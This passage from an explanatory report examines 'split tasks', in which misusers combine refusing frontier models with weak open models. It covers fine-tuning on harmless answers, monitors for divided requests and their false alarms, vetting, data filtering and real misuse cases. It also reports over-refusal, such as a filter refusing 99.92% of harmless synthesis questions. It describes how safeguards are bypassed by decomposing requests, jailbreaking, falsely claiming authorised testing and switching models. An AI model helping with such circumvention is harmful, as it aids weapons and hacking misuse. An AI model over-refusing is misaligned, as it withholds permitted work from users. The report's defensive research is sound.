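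| Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers | 71.1% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7 percent of its gap to Claude, and the other two models recovered percentages between those of the two Llama models. The gaps differ because each model starts from its own score. If the small Llama model started 6 points behind Claude and the large one 4 points behind, both would have gained about 1.5 points.

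As a control, the researchers trained each weak model on questions and answers it had written itself. This helped little or made the model worse, which indicates that the gain came from Claude's answers and not from the training procedure. Single-model decomposition served the same purpose in the earlier experiments.

The textbook control tested whether public information would work as well as the frontier model's answers. It didn't, even after the researchers turned the text into questions and answers to match the format of the other training data. They conclude that publicly available data is not enough for this kind of training. The test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the textbooks covered only high-school to undergraduate chemistry, and specialist literature might have taught the model more. The control also did not test what a person could learn by searching for information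 on the task itself.

Answer length could have produced a false result, because the graders tended to score longer answers higher. On the task where length mattered most, the researchers estimated that doubling Llama's answers from 4,000 to 8,000 characters might look like a 44 percent recovery, more than their main result. They therefore aimed for answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded any more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter. They controlled length this way in every experiment except one, in which adding more training answers helped on some tasks but soon stopped helping on others.

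For four of the tasks, Kaunismaa and colleagues also checked whether Llama's answers followed a workable overall plan. After training, the share with a workable plan rose from 0 to 11 percent on one task, fell from 23 percent to 0 on another, and barely changed on the other two. When the researchers supplied a correct plan, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one. Training seems to have improved the model's ability to work out the details of a plan more than its knowledge of which plan to follow.

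Putting harmless examples in the prompt, without any training, recovered at most 17.5 percent of the gap. This resembles automated decomposition, except that the examples came from a general collection and the weak model didn't choose them to suit the task. So the result doesn't show that training would work better than well-chosen examples.

### Newer frontier models and older open ones

The same Llama model improved more with each newer Anthropic or OpenAI model that supplied the answers. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71.1 percent of the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the gap to Opus itself. If Opus's lead over Llama were one and a half times Sonnet's on every task, Llama would have recovered only 47 percent of the gap to Opus.

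One task also raised the average a good deal. On that task, Llama outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recovered about 180 percent of the gap. If the average covers all eight tasks, Llama recovered a mean of about 56 percent on the other seven, which is still well above the 38.8 percent it recovered with Sonnet's answers.

The weak model was the same throughout, so an open-weight model can apparently become more useful to a misuser after release without any change by its developer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that in OpenAI's worst-case test of its gpt-oss models, harmful fine-tuning improved performance, especially in biology, but on average left the model below OpenAI's o3. That result could become outdated, because a later frontier model might supply better training answers than any that existed at the time of the test. Kaunismaa and colleagues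 recommend repeating such assessments often.

### How close the fields have to be

To see how far the benefit extends, the researchers trained Llama on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers from several fields and tested it on the same hazardous chemistry tasks. They also trained it on harmful chemistry answers obtained by jailbreaking Claude.

| Field of the training answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry | 50.9% |
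| Closest harmless field | 33.7% |
| Second-closest harmless field | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| A more distant branch of chemistry | 11.2% |
| Another distant branch of chemistry | 7.4% |

The closest field gives 33.7 percent here and not 38.8 because the researchers put together a different set of questions for this comparison.

If Llama had only learned to imitate Claude's style, the field would have made little difference, since answers in every field were similar in length and layout. The large drop between the second-closest field and the distant ones suggests that Llama learned something about the subject. In the earlier carrot cake example, recipes for other cakes would help much more than instructions for repairing a bicycle, even if both were just as neatly numbered.

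The exact order of the fields is less certain. Each figure for a harmless field has a standard error of 3.4 to 4.9 points, so chance could explain the difference between the two closest fields, or between the two distant branches of chemistry. These errors reflect how much the answers varied on the same tasks, and don't include variation from choosing other tasks or retraining the model.

The biology figure is too high as a measure of transfer to chemistry, because one of the eight tasks was mainly about a biological hazard. Other tasks partly tested general skills also used in other sciences, such as working safely or checking a product's purity. Some of the benefit from distant fields may come from this overlap.

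Kaunismaa and colleagues find these results somewhat encouraging for defenders, because a developer might prevent most of the gain by restricting only a narrow range of harmless answers. However, legitimate users in a neighbouring field also need the answers that improve the weak model most.

### What safeguards still achieve

Training on harmless answers recovered 33.7 percent of the gap and training on harmful ones recovered 50.9 percent, so limiting the adversary to harmless answers removed about a third of the gain. The researchers take this reduction as a measure of how much protection safeguards give. Their estimate may be too low, because they removed every training answer that mentioned a substance that appeared in the test tasks, and a real adversary with access to harmful answers would have kept those.

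The comparison also leaves out a misuser's easiest option with an unrestricted frontier model, which is to ask it for the answer. Claude's own unrestricted answers count as 100 percent on this scale and require no training. Safeguards that reliably blocked those answers would leave the adversary with 34 to 39 percent of the gap, a much larger reduction than a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in refusals were not that reliable. The researchers jailbroke the model both for the comparison and for the harmful training data, and a person who could do the same had little reason to train Llama.

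Training Llama on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus improved it more than training it on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 71.1 to 50.9 percent. Kaunismaa and colleagues argue from this that progress in frontier models outweighs the effect of safeguards. The comparison shows that a misuser limited to harmless answers can do at least as well as one with harmful answers from an earlier generation of models. But it doesn't show that safeguards on Opus achieve little, because harmful answers from Opus would presumably also have improved Llama more than those from Sonnet did.

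### Grading instructions without a laboratory

Nobody carried out any of the instructions, so every result depends on how well the researchers could judge them from the text alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) had used keyword rubrics for the same eight tasks. A rubric lists technical details that often appear in a strong model's answers, and a language model checks how many of them an answer contains. A cake recipe could get full marks for mentioning eggs, flour and the right oven temperature even if it said to add the eggs after baking. Sharma and colleagues also found that people trying to break their safeguards could raise their scores by getting the model to write very long answers.

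Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced the rubrics with anchored comparison. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares an answer with reference answers from strong models, called anchors. It does this separately for three or four subgoals, which for a cake might be mixing, baking and icing. The final score averages the differences on a scale from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors don't have to be free of mistakes, since they serve only as a fixed standard.

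The researchers then paid experts about $20,500 to judge which answer in each of 120 pairs, drawn from four of the tasks, would be more useful to a novice. Gemini matched the experts' choice on 88 percent of the pairs, and the rubrics matched it on 75 percent. Picking the longer answer matched it on 72 percent, so the rubrics were hardly better than measuring length. Using the rubrics would also have made the main result look more alarming, at 61.5 percent of the gap instead of 38.8.

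In this check, Gemini compared the two answers directly, without anchors, so the check supports Gemini as a judge more than it supports the full scoring method. Gemini and the experts also agreed less on how much better one answer was than the other, with a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The gap recovered depends on the size of such differences, so a result like 38.8 percent is less exact than it looks.

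In a second check, GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in good answers, for example by changing the order of steps. Anchored comparison lowered the score for about half of these mistakes, compared with 10.5 percent for the rubrics. Anchored comparison still missed more than a quarter of the most obvious mistakes. One serious mistake can ruin a procedure, so an answer with a good score might still fail in practice.

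A third check used harmless chemistry procedures that experts had tested and published. The published texts scored 4.6 on average, compared with 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same questions and 0.8 for Llama's. On the rubrics, however, the published texts scored no higher than Llama's answers and only about half as high as Claude's. Answers seem to score well on the rubrics when they resemble what a strong model would write, whether or not they are right.

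A model can close much of the gap to Claude and still give instructions that don't work. On 20 questions from the same source, training raised Llama's score from 0.8 to 1.4, closing roughly a third of the gap to Claude. That was still far below the score of the published procedures, which Claude didn't match either. The shortfall is probably smaller on the eight hazardous tasks, because these questions were at research level and the researchers think models are much better at the hazardous tasks.

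All the results come from eight tasks in one field. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues ask whether the method would work in fields that depend more on factual knowledge, such as biology. The mixed results on workable plans are a reason to doubt that it would work as well there.

### The cost of a strict filter

The researchers also tested a version of Claude protected by the input and output filters that Sharma and colleagues developed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company opened this system to the public for a week in February 2025 and invited people to jailbreak it. The system refused 99.92 percent of the researchers' harmless questions about chemical synthesis, including one about which chemical is the easiest and safest to make.

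Even this filter did not remove the effect, because harmless answers that it allowed still improved the weak model.

Filters of this kind can look much less restrictive when developers measure them on ordinary traffic. An early prototype refused about 44 percent of all conversations, but Sharma and colleagues' later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The next generation refused only 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of use, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. These averages are a poor measure of the effect on a small group of users. If one conversation in 10,000 were about harmless chemical synthesis, refusing all such conversations would raise the overall rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but chemists could not use the model for that work.

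Newer models still refuse harmless requests, some far more often than others. In a test of screening for biological hazards, *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of harmless records and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent. Claude Fable 5 didn't respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry when Anthropic launched it in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*. One company founder quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

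When a biology question sets off the filter, Fable 5's system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced these switches by about 85 percent. A switch inconveniences a legitimate user less than a refusal does. Switching might also make the answers less useful for training a weak model, since Llama learned less from weaker frontier models. Fable 5 came out too late for Kaunismaa and colleagues to test this.

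## Detecting and preventing split tasks

In a split task, the frontier model's developer sees only the requests sent to its own model, each of which looks harmless on its own. The weak model's developer sees nothing, because that model runs on a private machine. Only the user knows the goal and sees the finished result. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) points out that a frontier developer can link requests from the same account and monitor the tools it hosts, but generally can't observe the local model or the step where someone combines the pieces.

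A frontier developer can respond by judging requests together instead of one at a time, or by limiting who gets certain kinds of help. The developer of an open-weight model can't watch how people use it, so they have to take any precautions before releasing it.

### Judging requests one at a time

Brown and colleagues used their biology and cybersecurity questions to test how well a developer could detect divided requests. Some of the requests came from dividing the dangerous questions that frontier models refuse, and the others from dividing WMDP questions, which frontier models answer freely. A detector scored each request on how harmful it looked.

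The researchers report the results as the area under a curve, or AUC. The curve shows the share of harmful requests a detector catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags at each threshold for flagging. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

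| Detector | Jailbreaks | Divided requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, after training on examples | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Without further training, Llama Guard 3, a free safety classifier from Meta, did little better than guessing on requests from split tasks. Further training helped, but the training examples came from the same weak model as the test requests, an advantage few developers would have.

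The harmless requests in this test covered the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, so the detector could not rely on the topic. This made the test harder than monitoring a real service, where most requests have nothing to do with biology or hacking and a detector would easily pass them. But the people a developer is most likely to flag wrongly work in those fields, and the test represents them fairly well. GPT-5 refused about half of the divided requests, so many of them can't have looked harmless, which made the test easier.

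A stateful monitor evaluates each request together with earlier ones, so it has more evidence. The simplest kind reads a user's most recent requests. But an active user may have made hundreds of requests, most of them ordinary, and the classifiers Brown and colleagues considered could read fewer than 100 at once. So their monitor kept the 30 requests from each user that looked most harmful, however old. Whenever a new request arrived, a second model used this list to classify the user as harmful or not. If the user was classified as harmful, the service would refuse their later requests.

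The test used simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. The list raised the AUC of the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, perhaps because it was better at detecting what several requests had in common. Some of the improvement may also come from a change in what was measured. The lower figures appear to measure how well the models ranked single requests, and the higher ones how well they ranked users, for whom there was more evidence.

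### False alarms when misuse is rare

AUC averages a monitor's performance over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all users, but a developer can only use strict thresholds that flag few users. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow two bell curves of equal width, even a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 will catch only about 21 percent of harmful users when it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

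Suppose a service has 10 million users, and 100 of them are splitting harmful tasks. The table shows how this monitor and two better ones would perform. All the numbers are invented except the AUC.

| Monitor | Harmful users caught | Harmless users flagged | Flagged users who are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of 0.86, flags 1% of harmless users | 21 | 100,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Catches 80%, flags 1% of harmless users | 80 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
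| Catches 80%, flags 0.01% of harmless users | 80 | 1,000 | 1 in 14 |

Harmless users outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer helps much more than catching nearly four times as many harmful users. Brown and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single user's history, where false alarms became much more common when only a small share of the requests were harmful.

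A developer can add a second, more careful check. Suppose it also catches 80 percent of harmful users and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Running it on the users flagged in the table's second row would leave 64 harmful users and 1,000 harmless ones flagged. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. If the first check flags a security researcher because their work looks suspicious, the second probably will too.

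*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports the same difficulty in detecting groups of accounts that work together to copy a model by collecting its answers. The researchers' monitor could give reviewers a short list of mostly guilty accounts, but they found no usable setting for it when such accounts were as rare as they are on real services. They conclude that a monitor can find a group from its requests only if the group stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. A class of students working on the same assignment, for example, can look very well coordinated.

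The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. Russinovich and colleagues list several responses short of blocking a user, such as giving a less detailed answer, asking for more context or passing the case to a reviewer. A developer that only asks for more context can tolerate many more false alarms than one that closes accounts.

### Comparing requests across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extends monitoring from single users to many accounts at once. It describes a system that works while requests are coming in. A language model first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. It groups similar conversations into clusters,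 regardless of which accounts they come from. Each new conversation joins the cluster whose centre is nearest to its embedding, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.

A second language model reviews a request when the request is suspicious by itself or when a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious conversations. It reads the new request alongside the most suspicious related ones and decides whether to refuse it. The system is fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every past conversation. About 99 percent of requests had almost no added delay.

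The researchers tested the monitor on a weak and a strong model working together. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b received difficult tasks from security competitions and passed parts of them to agents running GPT-5.2, which were not told the overall aim. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the tasks alone and 37 to 40 percent with GPT-5.2's help. When set to raise few false alarms, an ordinary monitor that read each conversation separately caught only about 20 percent of these split attacks, though it caught nearly all attacks within one conversation.

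The main test mixed the attacks with harmless conversations, mostly records of coding agents and web assistants. The table compares the two monitors at similar false-alarm rates. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
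| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering caught roughly 6 to 12 percentage points more attacks, and caught them earlier. But the figures overstate how many attacks it prevented, because the agents may already have completed several steps before the first refusal. The ordinary monitor did better here than one would expect from the 20 percent, probably because an attack involves many requests and the monitor has to refuse only one of them.

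False alarms remain a problem even in this test. One set of traffic contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. Refusing 1.47 percent of the harmless ones would mean about 400 refusals, so most refusals would have affected honest users even if the monitor had stopped every harmful conversation. Harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than 1 in 100 on a real service. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage of clustering shrinks when the amount of harmless traffic becomes very large.

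Six people with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months, and the researchers used the results to improve it. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to jailbreak a model tend to repeat variations of the same attempt.

Clustering works when the pieces of a task are at least slightly suspicious and resemble one another. Hacking competition tasks probably meet both conditions more often than other harmful tasks. In the earlier example of the sorting program with a forbidden word, the strong model received only a request for a sorting program. That request isn't suspicious, and it most resembles requests from people who want to sort lists.

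### Finding requests with the same purpose

The pieces of a project can also differ greatly. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of someone building a robot, who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. A standard embedding would put the first question near other questions about batteries and far from the one about motors.

The researchers instead trained a small model to place questions with the same aim close together and questions with different aims far apart. They created the training data by dividing various aims into questions. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the closest earlier questions. Another language model, the judge, reads them together and decides whether the underlying task is harmful.

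With one retrieved question, a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 49.5 percent of the questions that came from harmful aims. With five, it flagged 76.5 percent, and about 91 percent of its flags were correct. Giving it five questions that definitely came from the same aim raised the share only to 77.5 percent, so most of the remaining misses were due to the judge and not to the retrieval. A larger judge, Qwen3 14B, flagged only 58.5 percent of the questions that came from harmful aims, though 95 percent of its flags were correct.

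Liao and colleagues also tested the retrieval on its own among 50,000 questions from real users. The closest match had the same aim as the question tested 95.7 percent of the time. This fell to 77.2 percent when they added five similar-looking questions with different aims for each question tested. On questions from harmful aims, with still more competing questions added, the best of the five retrieval models they compared scored 62.2 percent.

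Unrelated traffic was therefore a smaller problem than questions that look alike but serve different purposes, and a large service gets many of these. A wrong match can also add a stranger's question to the evidence against an honest user. Liao and colleagues warn about this and present their method as a way to prioritise cases for review, not as a complete defence.

### Recording what a user has obtained

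Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman propose, records what the model has produced for each user, regardless of the reasons the user gives for their requests. Experts first write a list of harmful projects and the components each one needs. After every session, a language model reads the answers and marks which components they contain. The monitor adds these to the user's record and never removes any. It flags the user once the record contains a set share of any one project's components.

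Suppose the project is a puppet show, which needs a script, music, puppets and a stage, and the monitor flags anyone who has three of the four. A user gets a script in the first session. In the second, the user gets some music and another script, which brings the total to two because the monitor counts scripts only once. In the third, the user gets a design for the puppets, which brings the total to three, and the monitor flags the user.

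Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors that used the same language model, on 336 cases involving phishing or an incendiary device. The percentages they report correspond to the following counts if half the cases were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | False alarms (of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 121 | 7 |
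| Magnet | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions clearly helped, since judging each session alone missed more than half of the attacks. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the second detector, which could easily be chance. Six false alarms in 168 is 3.6 percent, which would mean more than 350,000 people wrongly flagged on the hypothetical service with 10 million users. The rate for ordinary users may be lower, because the cases counted as harmless included failed attacks as well as real conversations.

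Magnet can only detect projects that an expert has thought of and broken down in advance. It also records only what the frontier model produced. In the tests, models from a single family did every part of the task. When a weak model does the flagged parts, they never enter the record, and the user may stay below the threshold. The developer could lower the threshold, but would then flag more people who need some of the parts for honest reasons.

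All these monitors need some evidence of which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that if a service can't link requests to one person, no monitor that relies on the requests alone can dependably stop persistent misusers without blocking many legitimate users. They suggest going beyond the requests by using, for example, reliable proof of identity, payment details or permissions that cover only certain uses, but note that such measures make a service harder to access.

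### Vetted access to dual-use help

A developer that knows who its users are can take this into account when deciding what help to give. This matters most for dual-use work, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model that the company released under two names in June. The general public could use Fable 5, which switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. Mythos 5 was for approved organisations and had fewer of these restrictions.

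In biology and chemistry, Anthropic at first redirected most requests, whether or not they looked harmful. Restricting a whole subject is blunt, but it suits split tasks better than refusals that depend on signs of harm in the request or answer. It also covers the hard parts of a well-divided task, which show no such signs.

The restriction reduces but doesn't eliminate what a misuser gets from the newest model. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and its answers could still be far better than those of a small open-weight model. The restriction also covers only the listed subjects. In the code experiment by Jones and colleagues, the frontier model did ordinary programming, which Fable 5 would do for anyone.

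Honest users bore most of the burden of the classifiers, which intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions overall but presumably far more often for biologists and security staff. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Restrictions meant to prevent misuse also made it harder for outsiders to check what the model could do.

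Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version allows anyone to look for vulnerabilities in software, but not to develop ways to exploit them. Users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. The system still sends several kinds of dual-use work to the Opus models, including life sciences research and development and penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses.

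Professionals who need this help from the stronger model can apply to a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government. At first, only certain US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, although the company planned to admit others. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the November version, says that vetted organisations get access through the programmes, and that security teams can also apply for advanced capabilities in some of the cheaper Claude models.

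Even with better classifiers, narrower restrictions involve a trade-off between blocking misuse and allowing legitimate research. A classifier can learn to distinguish medical questions from questions about weapons, but the harmless part of a split task may be exactly what an honest researcher would ask, and then no classifier can block one and allow the other. Vetting bases the decision on who is asking. A university laboratory has a name, an address and a reputation to lose, so its questions are less worrying than the same questions from an anonymous account.

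Vetting can still let in someone with harmful aims who works for an approved organisation. It also keeps out many legitimate users. A student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory abroad may have good reasons to ask but no institutional backing that Anthropic would recognise.

### Storing conversations

A monitor can compare a request only with requests the service has kept. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. The company promised not to train models on this data, to log each time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

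Some customers objected to the new policy, and DeepLearning.AI reports that several evaluators withheld their own test questions from Fable 5 because of it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system in which business customers keep the data on cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without data retention.

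Anthropic says the new system will still let it detect and respond to misuse. That may be true within one customer's records, but if each customer holds its own data, it is less clear how a monitor could compare requests across customers, as the clustering system does across accounts. A company that reviews its own conversations also has little incentive to report itself, though businesses with contracts are probably not the users Anthropic worries about most.

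Stateful monitors create a privacy problem even if nobody outside the company sees the data. The monitor that Brown and colleagues designed keeps a list of each person's most suspicious requests. For a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who asks about poisons, that list would contain the questions that look worst out of context. Liao and colleagues add that a service would have to settle questions of consent, access and auditing before searching people's past conversations this way.

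### Removing hazardous knowledge from open models

Monitoring and vetting apply only to models that run on a developer's servers. For a model that anyone can download, the developer can instead remove hazardous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

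But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so how well filtering works against split tasks depends on whether the frontier model will supply what the filter removed.

Suppose a weak model's training data is filtered to remove all text that reveals how a certain film ends, and somebody wants the model to write a review that gives away the ending. Without the filter, the weak model could easily have supplied the ending itself. Now it can't, and a frontier model that refuses to reveal endings won't help, so splitting the task fails. If the filter had removed the actors' names instead, the frontier model would supply them, and the review would be no harder to write.

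Filtering and refusals therefore support each other when the missing knowledge is dangerous by itself, but filtering does little against a split task when that knowledge is ordinary and also useful for harm. The same should hold for the training method that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested, because harmless answers can restore only what a frontier model will explain. Filtering also doesn't help if the person can find the missing information in a library or online.

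Hacking is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons, because much of it is ordinary programming skill used for harm. A developer can't remove that skill without making the model worse at the work most customers want. Filtering may also leave a capable open model strong enough to do most of a task alone. If filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 percent, someone who had downloaded it and removed its refusals would still need little help from a frontier model.

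Filtering training data also affects every user of the model equally. A security team can apply for access to Mythos, but if a downloaded model never learned the material the team needs, the team would have to add it through prompts or further training. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that further training would be slow.

Russinovich and colleagues also recommend making it harder to remove refusals from open models. They would judge such defences both by how often a modified model refuses and by whether it can still plan a long task and combine the pieces. A model that lost those abilities along with its refusals would be poorly suited to splitting tasks with a frontier model. A person could still divide a task by hand, but would find it much harder to do so repeatedly and at scale.

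## What reports of real misuse show

AI companies and security firms regularly publish accounts of how criminals and state agencies use AI models. None of the cases below clearly shows the whole pattern that researchers tested in the laboratory, though two come close. The cases fall into four groups.

| Pattern | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Divided requests | Gives one model a harmful project in pieces |
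| Separate jobs | Uses several models, each for a different kind of work |
| Switching | Takes a refused task to another model |
| Full split | Gives a refusing model the hard, harmless-looking parts and an open-weight model the flagged ones |

The patterns can overlap, and an outsider often knows too little about an operation to tell which one it fits.

### Divided requests to one model

OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking malware developer. ChatGPT refused the developer's direct requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that also have ordinary uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no sign that this gave the developer anything unavailable from public sources.

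OpenAI mentions no second model in this case, but it couldn't observe the assembly. If the developer had used a downloaded model for that step, the case would be a full split, and OpenAI's records would look the same.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian developer of surveillance malware split projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller sessions.

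A group of weapons engineers in Yemen gave several copies of Claude different roles, such as writing code and reviewing it, and hid what the software was for. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

In both cases, some of the requests were suspicious enough for Claude to refuse. A Russian procurement manager's requests were more like the harmless subtasks in the experiments. The manager used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, probably for military customers. Anthropic writes that such activity is hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

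Cisco's security team, Talos, studied logs of prompts left on hackers' own computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that criminals broke projects into fragments too small to look harmful, though many of them didn't have to. In Talos's own account, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) writes that most of the time the hackers told the model they had permission, and it complied.

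The January 2025 explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel also belongs with the single-model cases. Police said the man responsible had used ChatGPT while planning it, and reported no second model. But the case fits this pattern only loosely, because asking a chatbot several questions isn't by itself evidence of trying to get around its refusals.

### Several models for different jobs

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use more than one AI model. The report gave no figures, so it is unclear how common this was or how fast it was growing. One example was an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

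In another case, a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and work on malware. They also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's family of open-weight models, apparently to find targets and write emails to them in bulk. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they went ahead, or which model they used if they did. The group was interested in combining the two models, but nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that a refusal from ChatGPT prompted this.

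People often combine models because each has different abilities or costs. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. A small model from another company suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and an image model made profile pictures. Claude did the main deceptive work because its instructions looked like an ordinary role-playing app's.

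In Bangladesh, someone used Claude to write fake news and prompts for images to illustrate it. Claude couldn't generate images, so the person probably gave the prompts to another model.

Attackers have also used open-weight models alongside frontier models in attacks on computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, the security firm CrowdStrike examined four groups that were active between May and August 2026 and used mostly Claude models, along with DeepSeek's open-weight ones.

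These are the same kinds of model that the experiments paired, but the groups got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the attacks were authorised security testing. Someone who can persuade Claude to help with an attack has less need of another model for the parts Claude would otherwise refuse.

Amazon's security staff found that a hacker who attacked Fortinet firewalls used at least two commercial model providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports that the hacker used AI for several tasks, including planning. The attacks mostly failed except against the easiest targets, so using two providers did not make up for the hacker's lack of skill.

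### Taking a refused task elsewhere

The clearest example of switching comes from the Talos logs. Biasini describes a hacker who switched from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task without any refusals. Since the uncensored model could do the whole task, the hacker had no reason to split it.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a user who was refused switched to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

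OpenAI concludes that the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, but that doesn't establish that another model did the planning. The user's first request already contained a plan with six elements, and one of the user's reports claimed that 300 people in the province worked on such operations, so people could have finished the plan without a model.

The user's reports also claimed that teams in the province had experimented with locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and the claim was about the wider programme, not the refused request. One account that posted the campaign's hashtag labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models. The campaign may well have used another model for images, but the evidence doesn't show that anyone used one for the refused planning task.

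It is unclear how much ChatGPT helped a hacker who breached Mexican government systems. The security firm Gambit found that the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information (Claims Journal, 2026). Gambit says ChatGPT supplied further help, while OpenAI says its tools refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT answered some requests and refused others. Either way, the hacker was moving between two closed models with safeguards.

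Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai whose AI agent had accidentally exposed the hacker's files online. The hacker relied mainly on DeepSeek and had done no more than test Claude. Unit 42 also found signs of work with OpenAI's Codex, but no chat logs survived. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

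Unit 42 infers that such controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. This is plausible, but price, language or easier access from China could also explain the choice. The hacker used DeepSeek through its developer's service rather than downloading it. DeepSeek also did both the hard and the objectionable parts of the automated attacks, but those attacks all failed to breach their targets. The hacker's confirmed successes, including data theft from three organisations, came from separate manual attacks.

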